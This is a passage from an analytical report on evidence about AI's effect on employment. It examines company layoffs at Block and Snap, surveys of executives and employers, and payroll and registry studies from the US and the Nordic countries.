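Motives can't settle whether a particular explanation is true, since people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right. It is more useful to ask what the company can show. Human Resources Director observed that a plan which can't name the work it is redesigning looks a lot like plain cost cutting. Four questions follow from this idea:

1. Which tasks did people stop doing? "Answering billing questions" is something an outsider can check, and "working faster" is not.
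2. Which AI system does those tasks now, and was it in regular use before the cut? If the system came later, the company was acting on a forecast.
3. Did output hold up afterwards? If it fell, the company may simply be doing less. If it held, AI may have filled the gap, but so might the slack in an overstaffed company.
4. Did the company rehire people for the same work, or move it to contractors or a cheaper country? Either would suggest that the work still needed people.

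Block has the strongest case among the companies for which there is enough information to judge, mainly because of the third question. Its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, with about 40 percent fewer staff than in February. Spending on product development fell 11 percent over the same period, according to 商傳媒. Dorsey said in August that Block was shipping products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*), though this is his own assessment.

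But gross profit is a rough measure of how much work a company does. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out items such as restructuring charges, nearly doubled. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed this almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans rose 40 percent to $19 billion. A company can lend much more money without many more engineers, whether or not it uses AI, and some of the cost appears only later, when borrowers fail to repay.

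Block's layoffs are harder to tie to tasks that AI can do. According to Burleigh, Dorsey said on a podcast that he and his colleagues decided how many jobs to cut by asking how few people Block would need to keep its service running, comply with its regulators, and grow enough to keep its promises to investors while rebuilding around AI. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in three weeks. A company that had never used AI could do the same exercise and find that it employed too many people. Block also laid off people it had recently hired to work on AI, as Fortune (2026) reported, which suggests that it did not choose the jobs by matching them to what its tools could do.

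The dates are unclear too. Burleigh writes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 impressed Block's leaders over the 2025 holidays, but both models appear to have come out only in February 2026. Either Burleigh names the wrong versions or the leaders decided on the layoffs before those models were available. Either way, although Block had already been using its own AI tool, Goose, its leaders can't have had long to see new models take over anyone's work, so a large part of the cut must have rested on what they expected AI to do.

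Block reversed some of the layoffs. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that about four people had returned by mid-March, including one who had been told that the layoff was a "clerical error". SightsIn Plus reported that Richard Hesse, a technical lead, was the only member of his team whom Block kept. He spent days persuading managers that he could not maintain critical customer systems alone, and the company agreed to rehire several colleagues. In March, AI could not enable one person to do that team's work. Dorsey admitted that there had been mistakes and said Block had kept some extra staff to allow for them.

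However, a handful of people out of 4,000 is a small reversal, and Block was cutting jobs again by November. The new cuts fell on customer operations, risk operations and learning content, where much of the work is routine. Dorsey seems to have been right that Block could run with about 6,000 people. It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI, because software companies can sometimes keep running without it after losing most of their staff. Twitter lost roughly 80 percent of its employees after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, before coding agents were useful. The site kept running, although its advertising revenue fell sharply. AI probably explains part of Block's cut, and over-hiring probably explains another large part.

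Snap's case is much weaker. Spiegel named no AI system and described the tasks only as "repetitive work". He gave three examples of small teams using AI tools to make progress, on the Snapchat+ subscription, the advertising platform, and the infrastructure for a lighter version of the app. But The Next Web reported that the cuts hit the product and partnerships teams hardest, and negotiating with partners isn't an obvious example of repetitive work. Snap's estimate at the time of 12 percent revenue growth covered the quarter before the layoffs, so it can't show whether Snap maintained its output after them.

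Snap had enough reason to cut 1,000 jobs without AI. It had a long history of losses, and an investor had asked for the same number of cuts two weeks earlier. That doesn't make Spiegel's memo dishonest, since he never claimed that AI had taken over the work of those 1,000 people. To support the stronger claim in the headlines, Snap would have to show which of the departed employees' tasks its AI tools now do and how many are no longer done at all.

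## Surveys of executives and employers

Chief executives have less reason to exaggerate or hide AI's role in layoffs when they answer a central bank's survey than when they write a layoff memo, because the bank publishes only totals, while they know that investors, staff and customers will read the memo. Surveys also reach the many employers that never announce a layoff.

The two most quoted surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment at their company, while in the other, about four in ten employers expected to cut staff because of it.

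### The four-country study of executives

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organization that circulates economists' work, published the study in February and a revision in March. Central banks ran the surveys in the US, the UK and Germany, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The samples ranged from about 600 companies in Australia to about 2,700 in Germany, according to slides the team presented in June. In the US and UK, recruiters first telephoned the executives to confirm who they were, an important check because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

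The main question was how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Executives chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent. They then answered the same question about the next three years. In the averages, effects of more than 5 percent counted as 7.5 percent and smaller ones as 2.5 percent.

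| Country | No effect in past three years | Average effect, past three years | Average expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| UK | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | −0.1% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.1% |
| All four | over 90% | 0.0% | −0.7% |

Other versions of the headline figure exist. Rogelberg wrote "nearly 90%", and the abstract of the February version had "over 80%" of firms reporting no impact on either employment or productivity. These figures can all be right. If 9 percent of firms reported an effect on employment and a different 11 percent reported one on productivity, 80 percent would have reported neither.

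Only 69 percent of the companies used AI. If the rest reported no effect on employment, about 13 percent of the companies using AI reported an increase or a decrease.

Only 63 percent of the same executives expected AI to have no effect on staffing over the next three years, while 18 percent expected a small reduction and 8 percent a large one. On average, they expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, which implies about 0.8 percent more output. This scale effect is only about half as large as it would need to be to protect jobs. In the simple formula for demand, it corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5.

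Yotzov and colleagues translate the 0.7 percent into 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. The executives' answers probably imply a larger loss, because the average weights each country by its number of survey responses, and Germany had more responses than the US. Weighting by workforce instead (roughly 160 million people in the US, 46 million in Germany, 34 million in the UK and 14 million in Australia) gives a loss of about 2.4 million jobs, or 0.9 percent.

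Few of these losses would appear in a count of layoffs. Some of the companies that expected reductions in the British survey also said how they would make them, and hiring fewer people accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction.

The study also counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI, which may partly explain why British wholesalers and retailers expected larger job losses (2 percent) than information and communications companies did (1.3 percent).

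### The World Economic Forum's 41 percent

In late 2024, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers, with over 14.1 million workers in 55 economies, about their plans for 2025 to 2030. It published the results in January 2025 in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025).

Two questions in the survey produced nearly the same number, which has led to confused coverage. One asked employers how they planned to change their workforce in response to all the major trends affecting them, including technology, demographic change and economic uncertainty. Forty-one percent foresaw "staff reductions due to skills obsolescence". That figure isn't specific to AI, since skills can become obsolete for other reasons.

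The other question seems to have been about AI alone. A CNN story that KSL carried as *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030* reported that 41 percent of employers intended to downsize as AI automated certain tasks and 77 percent planned to train staff to work alongside AI. In the question about all trends, 85 percent planned to train staff, so CNN must have taken its figures from elsewhere in the report. eWeek merged the two findings, attributing the 41 percent to AI and giving skills obsolescence as the reason.

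Both versions of the 41 percent count employers, not the jobs they expected to cut, so a bank that planned to close one ten-person team counts the same as a bank that planned to halve its staff. In the question about all trends, 70 percent also intended to recruit people with newly needed skills, so at least 11 percent must have planned both to cut and to recruit. The report as a whole predicted a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030 (Workplace Journal's *Future of jobs report 2025*). Till Leopold, one of the report's lead authors, did not think the planned cuts pointed to an employment crisis (Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI reshapes jobs, but experts say upskilling, not mass layoffs*).

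### Later surveys that separate layoffs from hiring

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked companies in its region about AI every August since 2024. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports the 2026 results. Among service companies that used AI, 4 percent had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while 13 percent had hired more, in some cases to help the company use AI. OpenAI is recruiting technical ambassadors for a similar reason, on a larger scale. Over a third of the service companies using AI had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported a layoff due to AI.

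These percentages cover only service companies that use AI, which were 40 percent of all service companies in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026. Among all service companies, the share with AI layoffs rose sixfold, from about 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent, but the base was so low that a few companies could account for much of the increase.

The New York surveys also give a rough check on employers' predictions. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reported that in August 2025, 13 percent of service companies expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, and nearly a quarter of those planning to use AI expected to hire fewer workers. The layoffs reported a year later were much rarer. The comparison isn't exact, because the prediction covered the months to about February 2026 and the later report covered the months after that. Still, it suggests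 that many companies that expect AI layoffs don't make them, or at least not that soon.

Chief financial officers in the US gave similar answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest gains. Companies both reported and expected a shift from routine clerical work toward skilled technical work. The main survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025 and had 603 responses, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026).

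The financial data company S&P Global asked businesses around the world whether AI had led them to increase or reduce their workforce over the previous 12 months. The share that had reduced it was 5 percentage points larger than the share that had increased it. The company's previous report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect on workforce size. Businesses expected the gap to narrow to 2 points over the following year, so not every survey shows employers expecting the effect to grow.

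### Why the results seem to clash

Most of the conflict between "nine in ten" and "four in ten" comes from comparing the past with the future. When Yotzov and colleagues asked about the future, 26 percent of the executives they surveyed expected AI to reduce employment. That leaves the gap between 26 percent and 41 percent to explain.

The World Economic Forum survey's longer time span and larger employers probably each explain some of the difference. Its respondents averaged up to 14,000 workers each, whereas a typical company in the British panel has a few hundred at most. In the British data, the expected loss was about half a percentage point larger for each tenfold increase in a company's staff.

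The questions also differ in whether they cover any job cuts or only the net change in headcount. Suppose an insurer uses AI to eliminate 20 jobs in claims and hires 20 more salespeople with the savings. It should answer yes if asked whether it is downsizing where AI can automate tasks, but "no effect" if asked how AI has changed its number of employees. Net figures across companies can also hide changes that offset each other. In New York, 13 percent of companies hired more people and 15 percent hired fewer, a balance of −2 points, even though AI had changed hiring at as many as 28 percent of them.

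A third difference is between the share of companies and the share of workers. Take an economy with 1,000 companies:

1. Nine hundred small companies have 50 employees each, or 45,000 in total. One hundred large companies have 2,000 each, or 200,000 in total.
2. AI has no effect on employment at the small companies. Each large company cuts 6 percent of its staff because of AI, which is 120 jobs, or 12,000 across all of them.
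3. A survey that counts every company equally finds that 90 percent report no effect. But employment has fallen by 12,000 out of 245,000, or 4.9 percent.

Averaging the effect across companies would also mislead, since it gives a fall of only 0.6 percent.

The example mostly doesn't explain the four-country study's results. The US, UK and German figures are weighted by employment, so a company with 2,000 workers counts 40 times as much as one with 50. The 89 percent for the US is therefore already close to a share of workers rather than of companies. Weighted the same way, the survey in the example would find that only 18 percent reported no effect. The example does apply to the Australian results, which are unweighted, and to any other survey that counts companies equally regardless of size.

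A bigger problem is that the study counts any reduction above 5 percent as 7.5 percent, so a company that cut 40 percent of its staff, as Block did, would barely affect the average. If the 8 percent of executives who expected a large reduction had 20 percent in mind, the predicted fall in employment would be 1.7 percent instead of 0.7. Only about 2 percent seem to have expected a large increase, so correcting for larger increases would offset little of the difference. A sample of about 1,100 US companies can also easily miss the few very large ones that account for many of the announced cuts.

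The executives' answers are compatible with the layoff announcements, because tens of thousands of AI layoffs could have taken place even if nine in ten executives truthfully reported no effect. A fall of 0.09 percent in US employment is about 140,000 jobs. By the end of 2025, Challenger had counted about 72,000 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI since 2023. The survey figure should be larger because it includes people whom companies never hired, though it is small enough that sampling error could account for it.

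### How much executives can know

Executives can't observe what would have happened without AI any more than outsiders can. They can easily remember a layoff, but may not notice that a department manager stopped asking for new staff because the existing team was getting more done. Denmark's central bank found from employment records that companies that adopted AI went on to hire fewer people than comparable companies, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Without a comparison group, an executive at one of the companies that adopted AI might have reported no effect in good faith.

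Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents' judgment by showing that executives' forecasts of sales and employment helped predict the results a year later. This is good evidence that executives know their own companies, but it doesn't test whether they can separate AI's effect on staffing from the effects of other factors.

About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025. On average, they thought AI had raised employment at their companies by 0.3 percent and would raise it by another 0.5 percent over the next three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans, but employees may know more about how useful the tools are in daily work. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all.

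The answers also predate the large gains that OpenAI's agents made during 2026. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected a reduction of 1.4 percent. If they responded to better AI in 2026 as they had in 2025, their forecasts will have become more pessimistic again. Such forecasts may be too pessimistic, however, since New York's service companies predicted far more layoffs than they later reported.

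## Payroll and employment records

Payroll records show how many people a company employed each month, whatever its executives say or believe about AI, but they don't show why the number changed. Researchers try to identify AI's effect by comparing employment in jobs it could affect a lot with employment in jobs it could affect only a little, then checking whether something else could have caused the difference. That check is the hard part, and much of the disagreement between researchers is about how well they have done it.

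### AI exposure scores

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Many studies use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published in 2024. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take the list of tasks for each occupation from O*NET, a US government database.
2. Rate each task. It counts as 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half, as 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced one widely used set of ratings.
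3. Average the ratings. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count as 1 and two as 0.5, scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5.

Occupations with high scores may not lose jobs, since demand may grow enough to make up for the time saved. The scores also describe what AI could do, whereas the Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use it. The Index estimates what share of queries to Claude relate to each occupation's tasks, and whether Claude was doing the task for the user or helping the user do it.

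A bigger difficulty is that the occupations exposed to AI have a lot else in common. Most are office jobs, many can be done from home, and they often require a degree. In each of the least exposed fifth of occupations, at most 35 percent of workers are graduates. Anything that makes it harder for young graduates to find office work can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in US payroll records

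*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. The paper first circulated in August 2025, and a revision in August 2026 extended the data to June 2026. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at companies that appear in the records continuously from January 2021.

The headline figure compares workers aged 22 to 25 in different occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

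1. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, their employment fell by about 11 percent, to 0.89 times its starting level.
2. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent, to 1.10 times its starting level.
3. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs.

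Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

Earlier versions of the paper put the shortfall at 13 percent and then 16 percent, and other publications still cite those numbers. They came from a different method, so comparing 13 percent with the current 19 percent exaggerates the increase. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

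Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, that figure wouldn't be the share of jobs AI has destroyed, because it can count one person twice. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in one group of occupations and raises it in the other.

The shortfall is also compatible with healthy employment overall. The exposed jobs made up about 57 percent of the age group's employment in November 2022, so the 21-point difference in growth equals about 12 percent of the group's jobs. The group holds less than a tenth of all jobs in the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 percent of the total. Total employment at these companies rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

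The shortfall in young workers' employment came from weaker hiring. Since 2022, hiring and leaving rates have both fallen for all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. The rate at which they left fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce.

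A general hiring freeze could produce the same pattern. People in jobs that require a degree mostly enter the labor market at 22 or later, so a freeze would hit exposed occupations hardest at this age. But the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. Some studies find that layoffs are unimportant, but a California study of unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

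When Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the use of Claude in each occupation into automation and assistance, only automation was associated with falling employment among young workers. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure had about 10 percentage points less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and the association was weaker among older workers. This is some of the better evidence that AI itself is involved, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

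Pay has hardly moved, and base salaries followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, at all ages. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so companies that want fewer young programmers may make fewer offers instead of lowering starting pay. The salary data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations.

### Comparing workers within the same company

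Exposed and less exposed workers tend to work for different companies, and those companies may do well or badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose there are only two employers of young people. A software company loses sales because its customers can no longer borrow cheaply, and it shrinks by 20 percent, while a hospital chain grows by 10 percent.

| | Exposed jobs, before | Exposed jobs, after | Less exposed jobs, before | Less exposed jobs, after |
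|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| Hospital chain | 100 | 110 | 900 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 1,000 | 1,070 |

Across all the companies combined, exposed jobs are 22 percent below where they would have been had they kept pace with the other jobs (830/1,070 = 0.78). But within each company, both kinds of job changed by the same percentage, so a comparison within companies would correctly find no effect of exposure.

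Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a statistical model that accounts for monthly growth or decline specific to each company. The gap for young workers was much smaller under this model. In the latest data, employment fell by about 6.6 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 10.7 percent in the second most exposed fifth, both relative to the least exposed fifth.

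The first of these estimates is fragile. The August 2025 version of the paper, which used stricter rules about which companies to include, estimated a fall of about 11 percent in the most exposed fifth. With the same rules but improved occupation codes and newer data, the estimate is about 5 percent. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if exposure made no difference. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up much better, but if AI exposure were the only cause, one would expect the largest and clearest effect in the most exposed jobs.

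A comparison within companies can also exclude some of AI's effect. If AI lets a company do without young recruits of every kind, or takes away its customers, the model excludes that effect along with the company's unrelated troubles. But it can't exclude a cause that affects one occupation everywhere, such as a shift of customer service work to cheaper countries.

### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and education

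US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so expensive borrowing could also explain the change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation, along with remote work and education, by comparing occupations that were similar in those respects. The table shows how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers companies that appear in the records from January 2018.

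| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure. The measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on companies that employ programmers and analysts. But removing technology companies from the sample changes the result only slightly, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Interest rates explain weak hiring in general better than they explain this gap.

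Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Remote work might reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train at a distance. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on the ADP records, AI exposure was still linked to junior hiring and remote work was not. Since the two teams used nearly the same method, the difference probably comes from the data, and nobody has yet shown which data are better suited to the question.

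Of the three adjustments, the one for education reduces the gap most, by half. After all three, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, and its effect may look like AI's because graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. Alternatively, AI may be good at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. There is some evidence for the second explanation in occupations with few graduates, where young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones. But the data aren't enough to determine how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

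The end of the pandemic hiring boom is another possible cause of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, because the fall began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employment in these jobs, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It had lost all of that gain by November 2022, and by June 2026 it had fallen about 17 points further. Both declines were roughly 5 points a year, so the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release.

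That counts against the view that AI caused the gap. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) raised a similar objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, with evidence that conditions in these jobs were already worsening before the chatbot existed. The start of the later decline is also hard to attribute to AI, since few companies could have changed how they worked within months of ChatGPT's release.

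Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction should have stopped in late 2022, when exposed jobs returned to their old position, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. If 2018–2019 was the normal level, this is a reasonable argument that another force besides the end of the boom has been at work. It doesn't show that the force is AI, and they say plainly that their results are descriptive rather than causal.

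### Whether the gap extends beyond ADP's customers

ADP's sample contains too many large companies and too many occupations exposed to AI to represent the whole country. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is more representative, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two, the survey had data only up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind their employment in the least exposed jobs by about 13 points in the ADP sample and about 2 points in the survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance.

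The two sources match closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 at ADP's customers. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did worse than less exposed ones in the ADP sample but much better in the survey. Some of this difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers to match the population. Counting respondents without the weights raises the survey's overall gap from about 2 points to nearly 5, which is still far below ADP's.

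So the 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, but it may be close for the industries most people have in mind when they talk about AI and office work. Some of the young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's customers may also have found similar jobs at small or new companies outside the sample.

Government payroll records cover nearly all employers but don't give workers' occupations, so L. C. Tucker of the Census Bureau used them to compare industries. Tucker found a similar fall in the hiring of young people in industries with high AI exposure. Those records, too, contain differences that began before ChatGPT.

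### Companies that adopt AI

An occupation has the same exposure score at every company, including those that have never bought an AI tool. Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't would be more direct, but ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. In the states that used Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest in the states that used it least. But the states differ in many other ways, and those that use AI heavily may have more of the technology companies that over-hired.

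Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used US résumés and job adverts to study hiring at individual companies. They identified companies that were adopting AI from the adverts, and compared their hiring of juniors with that of other companies. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which drew on their work, adopters cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023. Again, the change came from fewer people entering junior jobs.

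The main objection to Lichtinger and Hosseini's result is that companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company might buy AI because it has already decided to employ fewer juniors, or a new chief executive might make both decisions to cut costs. Job adverts are also an imperfect sign of adoption, because a company can use AI heavily without advertising for anyone to install it. The GitHub Copilot study discussed earlier deals better with the problem of companies choosing to adopt AI, and it also found less hiring of beginners, which makes Lichtinger and Hosseini's result more believable.

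By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a Danish study among those that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official employment records, so they could see who was using chatbots and what happened to their jobs.

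The linked records are a strength because very few studies elsewhere can identify which individual workers use AI. But the surveys ended in 2024, before companies had agents that could finish long tasks unaided, and a study of existing workers is poorly suited to detecting effects on people who were never hired. The result is therefore compatible with the Danish central bank's finding of slower hiring at companies that adopt AI.

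### Finland, Norway and Sweden

The Nordic countries keep employment records on almost everyone, so studies using them avoid the doubts about ADP's sample. ETLA, a Finnish economic research institute, repeated the main analyses of the first American paper using records for Finland's whole population. Its *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) reported no systematic displacement of young people in exposed jobs and no lasting differences in pay. Young workers' employment declined modestly, but in line with demographic change. When a country has fewer young people, it has fewer young workers even if the same share of them have jobs.

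An earlier ETLA paper had also found no significant difference in wages or employment between more and less exposed occupations in the two years after ChatGPT's release. ETLA thought structural and policy factors in Finland probably explained the contrast with the US. AI may have less effect where employers find it harder to adjust their staff, or the effect may just take longer to appear there.

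Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono used complete Norwegian data on employers and employees from 2015 to March 2025 and found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young people. They saw a small tendency in that direction, but it was not statistically significant, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Iacono thought it was too early to tell what would happen later.

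A study of Sweden's whole workforce up to June 2025 found that, within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5 percent in occupations exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 6.6 percent fall within US companies, but the methods and periods differ and the match may be a coincidence. The Swedish researchers attributed the extra difficulty for young people partly to AI, but the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy.

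Finland and Norway each have fewer than 6 million people, so even complete records contain few 22-to-25-year-olds in any one exposed occupation. A modest effect there could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The Nordic results are good evidence against a large, universal collapse in junior jobs by early 2025, but weaker evidence against an effect of the size found in Sweden. They do not cover 2026, when AI agents improved most.

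### The Yale Budget Lab and the occupational mix

The Yale Budget Lab looked for a larger effect across all ages. It measured how fast the share of US workers in each occupation had changed since ChatGPT's release and compared this with earlier periods of new technology. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should shrink and these shares should change unusually fast.

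One standard way to measure a shift in the mix of occupations is to calculate the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If office clerks fall from 12 to 11 percent of all workers, nurses rise from 5 to 6 percent, and nothing else changes, that share is 1 percent.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, October 2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before companies used AI widely. It found no relation between AI exposure scores and changes in employment or unemployment. The lab has since repeated the analysis, and Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (June 2026) reported that AI was still not causing major unemployment and that its effect so far resembled that of the internet's early years.

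This is strong evidence against the claim that AI had already displaced a large part of the workforce, but it is poor at detecting smaller effects. The total shortfall among young workers at ADP's customers is at most about 1.2 percent of jobs over more than three and a half years. A shift of a third of a percent a year would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary movement of people between occupations. The Yale and ADP results therefore don't conflict, and both teams agree that there has been no broad displacement.

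Yale's researchers also found no change over time in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. This helps rule out a wave of laid-off office workers who can't find other work. But a measure based on people's last jobs can miss new graduates looking for a first job in a field like accounting, and they seem to have suffered most.

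Freelance markets react faster than payrolls because clients can stop buying work without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which writing jobs on an online platform fell by 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. In another study, demand for freelancers with skills that AI could replace, such as translation, dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent. AI therefore created some work as it removed other work, but few translators can switch to machine learning.

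### The US labor market in December 2026

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. They estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 23 November 2026). The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

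The calculation extends the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a gap of about 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so of the gap is growth that the trend predicted but that did not happen, so more than half of the estimate depends on projecting the trend correctly.

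There is good reason to doubt that the old trend still applies. The US labor force shrank by 1 million over the past year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), so fewer people are available for jobs of any kind. But a shortage of workers can't easily explain why office jobs declined while other kinds of employment grew by millions. Besides AI, the researchers named higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

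They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it had barely changed. The difference is modest and adverts don't measure actual hiring, but it fits the payroll evidence on young workers.

RAISE US has a stake in estimates of missing jobs, since it began with more than $500 million to help workers through AI's disruption. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Large estimates make the group's work look more urgent, though its AI partners would presumably prefer smaller ones.

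Official figures for November 2026 show that U.S. job growth has nearly stopped. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force. People who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so low unemployment is only weak evidence that young people are finding jobs.

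AI doesn't appear to have caused November's job losses, either. Rainey listed losses of 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transport and warehousing and 12,000 in government. Waiters and warehouse workers have some of the jobs least exposed to AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the jobs report strong, saying that most people who want to work already have jobs.

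Some of the jobs that AI has created appear in national figures. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, or about a fifth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. One number shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because they are based on different trends. The work on each site is temporary, so developers would have to keep starting new sites just to maintain current construction employment. Construction as a whole added 8,000 jobs in November.

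### Why the headlines miss reduced hiring

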